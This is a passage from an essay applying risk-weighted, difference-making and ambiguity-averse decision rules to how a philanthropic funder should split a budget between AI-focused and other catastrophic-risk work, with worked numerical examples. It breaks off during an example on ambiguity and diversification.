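Biosecurity and nuclear work don't insure against everything that comes later, though. People who survive a pandemic still face the arrival of advanced AI, so preventing the pandemic replaces a very bad outcome with a gamble that could also end very badly. If some of those later outcomes are worse than extinction, a risk-averse donor has to count them too. Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* applies risk-sensitive decision theory to this worry. For most donors, who think extinction is about as bad as things could get, biosecurity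 and nuclear work are still closer to insurance than much AI-focused work is.

### The worked example under Buchak's rule

In the worked example, the world after the donation is worth S + 10(1 + 9a) points if timelines are short and L + 10(6 − 4a) if they are long, where a is the share of the donation that goes to AI-focused work and S and L are the values without the donation. Suppose the short-timeline world is so much worse that the donor cannot close the gap. Putting everything into AI-focused work adds 100 points to the short-timeline world and 20 to the long-timeline world, so L must exceed S by more than 80 points.

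The worst outcome is then the short-timeline world, and the donor has a 1 − p chance of the better one. With r(p) = p², the long-timeline world gets a weight of (1 − p)² and the short-timeline world gets the rest. If we call the weight on the short-timeline world w, the risk-weighted value of the option is

w[S + 10(1 + 9a)] + (1 − w)[L + 10(6 − 4a)]

Raising a from 0 to 1 changes this by 90w − 40(1 − w), or 130w − 40. The change is positive if w is above 4/13, the same number as the expected-value threshold, but w has replaced p. The donor switches to AI-focused work when

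1 − (1 − p)² = 4/13, so p = 1 − √(9/13) ≈ 0.168

Now suppose the long-timeline world is worse, by more than the 50 points that putting everything into other work could make up. The short-timeline world is now the better outcome and gets a weight of only p². The donor switches when

p² = 4/13, so p = √(4/13) ≈ 0.555

The table gives the choice at several values of p, with the weight on short timelines in brackets.

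| p | Expected value | Short-timeline world worse | Long-timeline world worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Other (0.10) | Other (0.19) | Other (0.01) |
| 0.2 | Other (0.20) | AI (0.36) | Other (0.04) |
| 0.3 | Other (0.30) | AI (0.51) | Other (0.09) |
| 0.5 | AI (0.50) | AI (0.75) | Other (0.25) |
| 0.7 | AI (0.70) | AI (0.91) | AI (0.49) |

For probabilities between 0.168 and 0.555, the donor's choice depends on which world is worse. That range includes Ord's forecast of about 0.2 and Kokotajlo's earlier one of about 0.5. Greater risk aversion, such as r(p) = p³, widens the range to between about 0.115 and 0.675.

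The donor never prefers to fund both kinds of work. As with expected value, each unit of funding moved from one to the other changes the total by the same amount, so the rule gives no fixed share.

The two kinds of grants do well in opposite states, but they don't hedge each other for a donor who cares about the whole world, because the short-timeline world remains the worse one wherever the money goes. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026) discusses pairs of gambles that rise and fall together, which mathematicians call comonotonic. The world with all the money in AI-focused work and the world with all of it in other work are such a pair. Mixing comonotonic gambles provides no hedge. Each percentile of the mixture is the weighted average of the same percentile of each gamble, so a rule that weights percentiles values the mixture at the same weighted average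 of their separate values.

Economists found the same all-or-nothing pattern in insurance. Doherty and Eeckhoudt (1995), in *Optimal Insurance without Expected Utility*, studied buyers who weight probabilities but value money linearly. If there is a single insurable risk and the contract is linear, such a buyer chooses either full cover or none. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, note that people often cite risk aversion to defend spreading their donations, and argue that this defence works only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make.

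A small donor with a concave utility function also gives everything to one option, but the threshold is different. If a point is worth twice as much in the short-timeline world because that world is worse off, the threshold is 4/22, or about 0.18. If a point is worth ten times as much there, the threshold drops to about 0.04. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², it is 0.168 in both cases because the ranking of the two worlds doesn't change. Someone who thinks caution should depend on how bad a disaster is has a reason to prefer the concave function, or to use both.

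These thresholds all assume that, apart from the donation, each timeline leads to one known level of value. In reality, each timeline could end well or badly. If the only possible endings were extinction and one good future, and the points measured how much the money raises the chance of the good one, the threshold would return to 0.308 for every donor. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, so 0.168 and 0.555 are a better guide to which way caution moves the threshold than to how far.

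### Which world is worse

Most people who work on AI risk would probably say that the short-timeline world is worse because it leaves less time to prepare. Forethought's estimates of the value of a future without a takeover partly support this. They rise between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios but fall between 2035 and 2045, so a funder whose "long" case lies mostly after 2045 can't assume that later is better.

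The answer also depends on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Most people alive today will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes, so accepting even a high probability of catastrophe can be worthwhile for them. Bostrom's models include concave utilities for years of healthy life, so the conclusion does not require risk neutrality. On this view, the world with long timelines may well be the worse one.

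Bostrom's argument is about how fast to develop superintelligence, which the donor in the worked example cannot affect. If the long-timeline world is worse, this donor's threshold for AI-focused work rises to 0.555. Surprisingly, a risk-avoidant donor with a p of 0.5 then gives everything to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, to protect people during the long wait for superintelligence.

### Funders large enough to change the ranking

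A donor may have a reason to split a donation if it can change which of the two worlds is worse. Suppose that without the donation, the long-timeline world would be better by 28 points. If all the money goes to other work, the short-timeline world is still worse, by 78 points. If it all goes to AI-focused work, the long-timeline world is worse, by 52 points. Giving 60% to AI-focused work and the rest to other work adds 64 points if timelines are short and 36 if they are long, which makes the two worlds equally good.

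When the AI share is below 60%, short timelines are the worse case and get the larger weight, 1 − (1 − p)², so moving money to AI-focused work helps if p is above 0.168. When the share is above 60%, long timelines are the worse case, and moving more money to AI-focused work does harm if p is below 0.555. The best AI share is therefore exactly 60% for every p between 0.168 and 0.555, which makes it a fixed share in the sense defined earlier.

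More generally, if the long-timeline world starts out better by D points, the fixed share is (D + 50)/130, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if D is between −50 and 80. The share doesn't depend on p within the range, but an error of 13 points in D moves it by ten percentage points. A funder would therefore have to estimate how much better one whole future is than another, rather than when AI will arrive.

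Few philanthropists are in this position. If extinction is even one percentage point more likely under short timelines, grants would have to cut extinction risk by about one point to close the gap. A $100 million budget is very unlikely to do that. All donors acting together would have a better chance, and governments a better one still.

### Several catastrophes and a risk-averse society

When the decision-maker is a whole society, its spending to avert catastrophes can change how well off it is. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that such a society, if risk-averse, cannot judge each catastrophe separately. They model risk aversion with a concave utility function instead of Buchak's rule. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the share it would have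 to give up.

In their simplest example, two future catastrophes are certain to happen unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. If society is moderately risk-averse, it would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one when the other will still happen, and 60% to avert both, well under 80%. Suppose averting each costs 35%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by averting only one. Paying for the first makes society poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more, and the second project is worth only 33% of what remains.

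Tackling the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the rest can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which society should avert the first if it can avert only one. Averting all three would be better, but averting only the second and third would be best. In their model, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up while the costs multiply, so the only general method is to compare every possible combination. If utility is logarithmic, society should simply avert each catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost. If risk aversion is high enough, society should avert exactly one.

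They apply the model to seven catastrophes, not including AI, using figures they describe as rough. In the model, greater risk aversion changes which catastrophes society should avert and does not simply increase the number. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but no longer avert bioterrorism or storms. At the moderate level, averting a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption and averting bioterrorism 4.7%. At the higher level, the values are 18% and 7.9%, because the climate catastrophe is rarer but much more severe.

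These calculations convert deaths into equivalent losses of consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare costs of catastrophes*, extend that method and find that society should be willing to pay a large amount to avoid major pandemics. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports a similar estimate for AI, in which Jones finds it worthwhile to spend at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk. If each estimate covers its own risk in isolation, adding the two would overstate what society should pay to avert both.

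In their model, averting one catastrophe is more valuable when others also threaten, provided risk aversion is stronger than logarithmic utility implies. This is because people who may become poor for other reasons have more need of what they can keep. Extinction reverses the result, since nobody would be left to be poor. A high risk of AI takeover therefore raises the value of pandemic work if people would survive the takeover in a much worse condition, and lowers it if nobody would survive, as in the earlier survival calculation.

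A private funder with $100 million is too small for the rest of the puzzle to apply. Martin and Pindyck note that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is a good approximation when the projects' total benefits are small, as they are for a grant that reduces one risk by a tiny amount. The funder can compare the next AI grant directly with the next pandemic grant, but the value of each still depends on which catastrophes governments will avert.

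## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

A $100 million budget is tiny compared with everything else that will determine how the century goes, so a funder who is risk-averse about how the world turns out has little reason to spread it. Many donors who do spread their money worry instead that their own contribution will achieve nothing or do harm. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. If two options make the same difference on average, a donor with this attitude prefers the one whose results vary less.

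The difference a donor makes is the value of the world after they act, minus the value it would have had if they had done nothing. This can be much smaller than the good they directly cause. Greaves and colleagues describe a woman who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before a better-placed rescuer can get there. She saves the child, but the other rescuer would have done so more efficiently. A funder who hurries to pay for a project that another donor was about to fund is in a similar position, except that the other donor can now spend the money elsewhere.

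A donor who is risk-averse about the difference they make can choose the opposite of what a donor who is risk-averse about the state of the world would choose. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck compares helping 100 million farmed shrimp, assumed to have a 10% chance of being sentient, with helping 1,000 people. On her invented numbers, helping the shrimp adds a million units of value if they are sentient and nothing if they are not, while helping the people is certain to add 40,000. Helping the shrimp therefore has the higher expected value, 100,000 to 40,000. A donor who is risk-averse about the state of the world has an even stronger reason to help the shrimp, because the worst possible world is one where vast numbers of them are suffering. But if a donor applies Buchak's rule to the difference made, with r(p) = p², the 10% chance counts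 as 1%, the shrimp programme is worth only 10,000, and the donor helps the people.

### Formal versions of the attitude

Buchak's formula stays the same here, but the outcomes are now the amounts of good the donor does. Their ranking from worst to best can therefore depend on which grants the donor makes.

Buchak's rule requires a person to be exactly as cautious about small sums as about millions. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, think this is too rigid. They also argue that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin toss choose between them, and Buchak's rule can violate this. With r(p) = p², a sure 25 points is worth exactly as much as an even chance of 0 or 100, but a coin toss between the sure 25 and that gamble is worth only 18.75.

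They defend weighted linear utility, a rule in which the weight on an outcome depends on how good or bad it is. Rethink Priorities includes a version among the risk profiles it has calculated for Donor Compass, its tool for recommending funds to donors. According to its *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, this profile gives less weight to very large benefits and more to very large harms.

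Another profile in the same guide multiplies every harm by five. Suppose an AI safety grant has an 80% chance of achieving 10 points of good and a 20% chance of doing 10 points of damage by speeding up dangerous research. Its expected value is 6 points, but multiplying the harm by five lowers that to −2, so a donor using this profile would not make the grant.

A donor can also apply a concave function, such as the square root or logarithm, to the difference their funding makes. The logarithm is an extreme choice because it falls without limit as the difference approaches zero. A donor who uses it will refuse any option with a slight chance of achieving nothing if another option has no such chance.

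### Two charities that succeed in opposite circumstances

Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor with $1,000 and two promising health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two outcomes are independent, splitting the money cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%.

Buchak analyses when such a split appeals to a risk-avoidant donor. In her example, the donor has $200, and every $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good. She begins with a "flat" status quo, in which the world would be equally good in every state without the donation. If each charity has an even chance of being the more effective kind, giving everything to one of them does 2 or 4 units of good, with an expected value of 3, the same as for an even split.

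With r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5. The value of splitting depends on how the two charities' results are related. If they always do well or badly together, splitting is also worth 2.5. If their results are independent, it is worth 2.625. If one does well exactly when the other does badly, splitting does 3 units of good for certain, so it is worth 3. The donor will still split if one charity is slightly worse, provided the loss in expected value is smaller than the gain from hedging.

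When the status quo isn't flat, a donor who cares about the world may prefer not to split. In one of Buchak's examples, a charity distributes vitamins effective against a disease that people may or may not have, so giving everything to it insures against the disease. If other donors have already given far more to one charity, giving everything to the other hedges the donors' combined bet. But for a donor who cares only about their own difference, the status quo is always flat, because doing nothing makes a difference of zero in every state.

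In the worked example, AI-focused work does best if timelines are short, and other catastrophic-risk work does best if they are long. Buchak's result favours splitting most strongly in cases like this, where the options do best in opposite circumstances.

### The fixed share in the worked example

The $100 million achieves the same number of points under both timelines when the AI share, a, satisfies

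1 + 9a = 6 − 4a, so a = 5/13 ≈ 38.5%

At this share the money achieves 44.6 points in either case, and the donor faces no risk at all.

If the AI share is below 5/13, the money achieves less under short timelines than under long ones, and if the share is above 5/13, it achieves less under long ones. The thresholds for a donor who is cautious about the world, with r(p) = p², therefore apply here too. When the share is below 5/13, moving money to AI-focused work helps if p is above 0.168. When the share is above 5/13, it helps only if p is above 0.555.

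For every p between 0.168 and 0.555, the donor therefore prefers 5/13 to any other allocation. Below that range the donor gives everything to other work, and above it everything to AI-focused work. So a donor with Ord's timelines and one with Kokotajlo's earlier ones could agree on a budget.

A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out can have a fixed share only if their grants are large enough to close the gap between the two worlds. A donor who considers only the difference they make has no gap to close, so the size of their budget doesn't affect the best share. With $1,000, they achieve far fewer points, but the points shrink in the same proportion everywhere.

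Milder caution narrows the range without changing the share. With r(p) = p^1.5, the share stays at 5/13 only from about 0.22 to 0.46.

How much expected value the balanced split gives up depends on p. At p = 0.5, putting everything into AI-focused work has an expected value of 60 points, so the balanced split gives up 15.4. At p = 0.2, putting everything into other work has an expected value of 50 points, so the split gives up 5.4. At p = 4/13, every division has the same expected value, so the split gives up nothing.

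Evidence that AI-focused work achieves more can lead a risk-weighting funder to spend less on it. Suppose the funder learns that a unit of this work achieves 20 points under short timelines instead of 10. The balanced share falls from 38% to 22%, because the funder now needs less AI money to do as much good under short timelines as under long ones. At p = 0.3, the risk-weighting funder would make this cut, whereas someone who maximises expected value would move the whole budget into AI-focused work.

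### Why smoother rules give no fixed share

A donor who uses a logarithm of the difference chooses a to maximise

p ln(1 + 9a) + (1 − p) ln(6 − 4a)

At the best share, a small change in a raises one term exactly as much as it lowers the other:

9p / (1 + 9a) = 4(1 − p) / (6 − 4a)

Solving for a gives

a = (58p − 4)/36

This holds for p between about 0.07 and 0.69. Outside that range, all the money goes to one kind of work. Within it, each rise of ten percentage points in p adds 16 points to the AI share, so this donor's budget is sensitive to the forecasts.

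Under weighted linear utility, the AI share also moves if the weights change smoothly. For example, the weight on each outcome could be inversely proportional to the good it does, so that an outcome worth 20 points gets five times the weight of one worth 100. The table compares the resulting AI shares.

| p | Expected value | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Weighted linear utility | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
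| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 53% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Under Buchak's rule, the best AI share stays at 5/13 over a range of values of p because the weights jump when the ranking of the two outcomes reverses. At p = 0.5, short timelines get a weight of 0.75 if the AI share is just below 5/13 and 0.25 if it is just above. A modest change in p changes both weights, but one stays above the threshold weight of 4/13 and the other stays below it, so the donor has no reason to change the budget.

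The logarithm has no such jump. When the money achieves almost the same under both timelines, an extra point is worth almost the same under both, and the donor behaves nearly like someone who maximises expected value. As soon as p differs from 4/13, this donor accepts a little risk for a better average. So to justify a fixed share, a donor needs a rule that changes sharply at the point where the outcomes are equal, not just a general dislike of risk.

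### Whether reducing a risk counts as making a difference

The example assumes that the money is certain to do some good under each timeline. But a grant to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly not decide whether humanity survives, even if it goes as planned, because either there will be no catastrophe to prevent or the grant won't be enough to stop it. Clatterbuck asks whether a grant makes a difference by lowering the chance of a catastrophe, or only by preventing one.

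If lowering the chance of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, the points can stand for reductions in risk and the 5/13 share still holds. It no longer holds if only preventing a catastrophe counts and the future that the grant might save is worth the same under both timelines. The donor then faces only two possible results, saving that future or achieving nothing, and with two results Buchak's rule picks the same budget as expected value. The donor therefore puts everything into one kind of work, switching to the other at p = 4/13.

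A donor who thinks this way might not fund either kind. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is weighted as if it were one in a trillion. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, who believes that work to prevent extinction has the highest expected value but that her $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. The same money would probably help someone if she gave it to a global health charity. Many people in her position choose the charity, saying that the alternative is too risky.

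The fixed share therefore suits a donor who worries about betting on the wrong timeline but accepts the much greater chance that any given grant will never matter. That combination makes sense for someone who values lowering the risk in itself. A donor who mainly fears spending the money for nothing has more reason to fund causes other than existential risk than to divide the budget between AI and pandemics.

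### The objection from stochastic dominance

Greaves and colleagues object to risk aversion about the difference one makes. They accept maximising the expected difference, since a donor who does so chooses the same grants as one who maximises the expected value of the world. Their main example, "Swap and sweeten", is a choice whose results depend on a fair coin. The numbers measure how good the world will be.

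| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + x on tails. With r(p) = p², the donor chooses A whenever x is less than 20, and maximizing the expected square root of the difference gives the same threshold. A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal chances, while B leaves it at 10 or 20 + x with equal chances, so B stochastically dominates A if x is positive. When x is between 0 and 20, the donor therefore rejects the option that is better for the world, because the difference they would make with it depends on the coin.

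The 5/13 share can fail in the same way. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that, without the donation, the short-timeline world would be worth 0 points and the long-timeline world 50. With the balanced split, the lower of the two possible results is about 45 points and the higher is about 95. Putting everything into AI-focused work raises these to 70 and 100, but with r(p) = p² a donor who is cautious about their own difference still chooses the split.

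In reality, the gap in value between the two worlds would be far too large for a $100 million budget to matter in this way. With a gap that large, neither budget would dominate the other if each timeline led to one known level of value. This gives some support to the first of Clatterbuck's two defences of the attitude, that it is a practical strategy for doing good. Donors can often estimate what their own money will do but have little idea how good the world will be overall, so they might do well to aim for a reliable difference and drop the rule when it leads to a dominated option.

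Tarsney argues that if a donor is uncertain enough about the value of the rest of the world, and that value is independent of what the grants achieve, the option with the higher expected value will usually dominate the more cautious one. This can happen even if neither option would dominate if the donor knew that value. So the strategy is least reliable for the donors most uncertain about the rest of the world, who also have the best excuse for using it. Clatterbuck herself suspects that it may not work very often.

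In *Better difference-making views*, Michael St Jules proposes a repair. The donor ranks the possible results of each option, and of doing nothing, from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10. Option A is better than doing nothing by 10 in both comparisons, while option B is better by 10 in the worst case and 10 + x in the best, so the donor correctly chooses B. The repaired rule never prefers a dominated option. But the donor now has to estimate how well the rest of the world will go, which they could previously ignore. The calculated differences may also not match the difference the donor would make in any actual state of the world.

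### Two funders who both play safe

Greaves and colleagues' other main argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky project that saves either no lives or four. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky project, they will certainly save four lives in total. If both choose the safe project, they also save four lives but do harm equivalent to losing 2x lives. With r(p) = p², each donor values the risky project at only one life, so both choose the safe project whenever x is below 1.

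Funders with opposite timeline bets can make the same mistake. Suppose p is 0.5. One foundation has an AI programme that would achieve 80 points if timelines are short and nothing if they are long. Another has a pandemic programme that would achieve 80 points if timelines are long and nothing if they are short. Each could instead run a mixed programme that achieves 35 points in either case, because running two teams costs more than running one. With r(p) = p², each foundation values its specialist programme at 20 points and chooses the mixed one. Together they achieve 70 points, but they would have achieved 80 in either case if both had specialised.

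People who care only about how well the world goes can also make choices that together lead to a worse outcome. Greaves and colleagues note that this can happen if people have false beliefs about each other's plans, or if they assign different probabilities to the same events, as two funders with different AI timelines do. Greaves and colleagues blame the beliefs in these cases, but they blame the preferences in the case of Rio and Renzo, because everyone there agrees on the facts.

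A harder case for Greaves and colleagues is two people who both care about the world but differ in how cautious they are about it. They too can end up with a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have reached. Greaves and colleagues suggest either that true benevolence requires one particular degree of caution, or that their definition of collective failure should exclude such cases. They admit that the argument is not entirely conclusive. The argument from stochastic dominance is stronger because it needs only one donor.

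Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But it is hard to justify limiting the group to the two of them. Greaves and colleagues suspect that the natural next step is to include everyone, which brings the donors back to caring about how the world goes.

If everyone who funds work on catastrophic risks acted as one group, they would apply the 5/13 share to their total spending. A small donor who was cautious on behalf of the whole group would then give everything to whichever kind of work was below its share. If other funders favoured AI over biosecurity as heavily as Coefficient Giving does, and the payoffs in the worked example were right, such a donor with a p between 0.168 and 0.555 would give only to other catastrophic-risk work.

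### What "doing nothing" means

For a foundation, doing nothing could mean leaving the money in the bank forever, giving it away next year or repeating last year's budget. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that donors have a workable baseline, but say that difference-making risk aversion faces a serious problem without one. A donor could instead compare each option directly with the others. This would avoid the problems above, but a risk-averse donor could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

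In the worked example, the share depends on the baseline. The figure of 5/13 comes from comparing every budget with spending nothing. If a funder compares them with last year's budget instead, and r(p) = p², then moving one unit to AI-focused work, which gains 9 points or loses 4, is worth 13p² − 4. This is positive only if p is above 0.555. Moving one unit away from AI-focused work is worth 13(1 − p)² − 9, which is positive only if p is below 0.168.

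For any p in between, the funder keeps last year's budget, whether that budget gave 10% or 90% to AI-focused work. So a funder that defends a fixed share by appealing to risk aversion first needs a reason to measure the difference it makes relative to zero spending. Otherwise the same rule would justify any split the funder started with.

One of St Jules's main objections is this kind of status quo bias. He is sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion, but thinks that someone who judges actions by their consequences has no reason to give one option special status. The bias also affects advisers. If a large funder runs a programme that might do enormous good or enormous harm, a cautious adviser may hesitate to recommend something safer, because the good that the programme might have done would count as a loss caused by the advice.

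Measuring the difference from inaction creates another problem. Almost any action has random side effects, such as changing when and where a tornado strikes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a tornado whether or not a donor acts, but acting would lead to one exactly when doing nothing would not. Acting is then equally likely to prevent a tornado or cause one. A donor who is risk-averse about the difference they make would rather do nothing, even if acting would also bring a small benefit.

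One of St Jules's remedies is an S-shaped function that discounts large harms as well as large benefits. This removes the bias against acting but doesn't restore the fixed share, because every outcome in the worked example is a benefit when measured from zero, and for benefits the function behaves like any other smooth concave function.

He also considers using every option as the baseline in turn and adding up the results. This gives no option special status, but adding a third option can reverse the choice between the other two. The method can even favour long shots. For example, a donor might have to choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the long shot is the baseline, choosing the certain life means a tiny chance of losing a million people, and a risk-averse donor gives that loss great weight. Someone who adopted risk aversion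 to avoid long shots would probably not want this version.

### Reasons to care about one's own difference

People often keep these preferences even after they understand the objections. Greaves and colleagues suggest that these people may really want a more meaningful life. Someone whose donations have saved hundreds of children from malaria has clearly done something significant, while someone who gave the same amount to prevent a catastrophe that never came may feel the sacrifice was for nothing.

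They doubt that this justifies the attitude. It is odd for a donor who finds meaning in helping others to find more of it in a policy that helps them less. They also note that wanting to make a large difference can mean wanting there to be a large problem. In one of their examples, a man hopes that a landslide is severe, so that he can save six people while fourteen die, instead of saving two while one dies. In the worked example, a funder who has put everything into AI-focused work achieves five times as much if timelines are short. If it cared only about its own difference, it would hope for short timelines even if it thought they were far more dangerous. That is a strange hope for a funder that wants the world to be safe, although it can't lead to a worse grant, since the funder doesn't control the timelines.

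Clatterbuck's second defence is that making a difference may have moral value of its own. People often think it matters whether someone brought about a good result, not just whether they made it more likely. They judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, even if both took the same risk. Some people also think that improvement is valuable in itself, so that a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same total happiness in the opposite order. If making a difference has this kind of value, it can be reasonable to want to secure some of it instead of gambling for more.

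Clatterbuck also denies that risk aversion about the difference one makes has to be self-centred. In her earlier work on animals, a philanthropist called Jane moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to helping farmed insects, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects are sentient. An onlooker might object that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing, without caring how meaningful Jane's life is. Similarly, Clatterbuck argues that humanity as a whole would have wasted something important if it devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen.

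These examples make it easier to see the attitude as a moral view, but they give only limited support to a fixed share in each donor's budget. The worry about humanity's resources is a reason to balance the total spent on different risks. If one foundation specialises in AI and another in pandemics, they can achieve that balance without either splitting its own money. The value of actually bringing about a good result applies to each donor separately, but it also supports counting only catastrophes that a grant prevents, and then the 5/13 share disappears.

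## Ambiguity aversion: acting without one probability for short timelines

Every rule so far needs a single value of p, the probability that timelines are short. A funder may not have one even after reading the forecasts. Defensible values run from about 0.1 to 0.7, and the forecasters disagree about how to read the same evidence, so settling on 0.4 would mean claiming to know more than anyone does. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and call people ambiguity-averse if they disfavour options whose probabilities nobody knows precisely.

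### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball. You first choose between winning $10 if it is black and winning $10 if it is red. You then choose between winning $10 if it is black or yellow and winning $10 if it is red or yellow. Many people pick black in the first choice and red or yellow in the second. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for black and two in three for red or yellow.

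No single probability for red fits both choices. Preferring black to red implies that red has less than a one-in-three chance. Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" implies that red has more, since yellow wins both bets. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because every bet pays $10 or nothing, and even a very risk-averse person would choose the bet more likely to win. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and by a consistent rule.

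According to Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), Ellsberg thought ambiguity depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and how far its sources agree. Forecasts of transformative AI disagree widely, and nobody can check their reliability against earlier cases.

### Three rules for a range of probabilities

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989. The person starts with a set C of admissible probabilities, calculates an option's expected utility under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

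V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C

In the urn, the chance of red could be anything from 0 to two thirds, so under the rule the bet on red is worth $0 and the bet on black $3.33. "Black or yellow" is worth $3.33 and "red or yellow" $6.67, which gives Ellsberg's pattern. The rule's connection with splitting comes from one of its axioms, which requires a person who is indifferent between two options to regard any mixture of them as at least as good as either.

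Alpha-maximin is less pessimistic. It takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities:

α × highest + (1 − α) × lowest

Here, as in Buchak, α is the weight on the best case, although Greaves and colleagues use it for the weight on the worst case. A person is ambiguity-averse if α is below 0.5, and α = 0 gives maxmin. Suppose two forecasters disagree about the weather for Buchak's trip to the beach, and the trip has an expected utility of 4.7 on one forecast and 3.3 on the other. A maxmin chooser values the trip at 3.3, and someone with an α of 0.25 values it at 3.65.

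Both of these rules look only at the extremes. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, also take account of how plausible each probability is. The person gives each admissible probability a weight μ, calculates the expected utility under it, and applies a function φ before averaging:

V = μ₁φ(EU₁) + μ₂φ(EU₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, the person averages the probabilities and maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, they dislike options whose expected utility varies a lot across the admissible probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That 20% is much less firmly grounded than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the person may want to be more careful when relying on it. Maxmin is the limiting case in which φ becomes infinitely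 concave.

### The worked example with p between 0.15 and 0.60

Suppose the funder thinks any p from 0.15 to 0.60 is defensible and cares about the difference its own money makes. The expected value of a given split changes steadily with p, so we only need to check the two ends of the range.

| AI share | Expected points at p = 0.15 | Expected points at p = 0.60 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.5 | 30 | 30 |
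| 38.5% | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 49 | 42.3 |
| 100% | 32 | 68 | 32 |

Maxmin puts the share for AI-focused work at 5/13, or 38.5%. At that share the money achieves the same under both timelines, so its expected value doesn't depend on p. At smaller shares, the expected value is lowest at p = 0.60, and moving money to AI-focused work raises that minimum. At larger shares, it is lowest at p = 0.15, and moving more money lowers the minimum.

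The same argument works for any range that contains the expected-value threshold of 4/13, or 0.308. If the whole range moves up 15 percentage points, to 0.30–0.75, the budget stays the same. If it moves up one more point, every admissible p favours AI-focused work and the funder moves the remaining $61.5 million there. So maxmin does give a fixed share, and a wider range allows the forecasts to shift further before that share changes.

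A maxmin funder whose range for p is 0.25 to 0.75 weights the two timelines exactly as a funder does who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and is sure that p is 0.5. Someone who saw only their budgets in this example could not tell which funder was cautious about known odds and which was unsure what the odds were.

Milder ambiguity aversion can remove the fixed share. With α = 0.25, the balanced split still scores 44.6, while putting everything into AI-focused work scores 0.25 × 68 + 0.75 × 32, or 41. With α = 0.4, the all-AI budget scores higher, at 46.4. It overtakes the balanced split at an α of about 0.35. So a funder can be ambiguity-averse, with an α between 0.35 and 0.5, and still choose the same budget as someone who maximises expected value using the midpoint of the range, 0.375.

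The smooth model gives yet another answer. If the funder puts equal weight on 0.15 and 0.60 and uses a logarithm for φ, the best AI share, a, maximises

½ ln(5.25 − 2.05a) + ½ ln(3 + 3.8a)

which gives a = 13.8/15.58, or 88.6%. This share is sensitive to the weights.

| Weight on p = 0.60 | Average p | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0.330 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.420 | 100% |

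A small change in how much the funder trusts one group of forecasters therefore moves a lot of money. A more concave φ brings the share closer to the maxmin answer. With equal weights, the share is 48% if φ(x) = −1/x⁴ and 43% if φ(x) = −1/x⁹. But for any smooth φ the share depends on the weights, for the same reason that a logarithm of the difference gave no fixed share when p was known.

### When splitting reduces ambiguity

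Buchak worked out when an ambiguity-averse donor gains by diversifying. Suppose each of the two charities in her $200 example has either a 25% or a 75% chance of doing 2 units of good per $100 instead of 1, and the donor doesn't know which. Giving all $200 to one charity then has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units.

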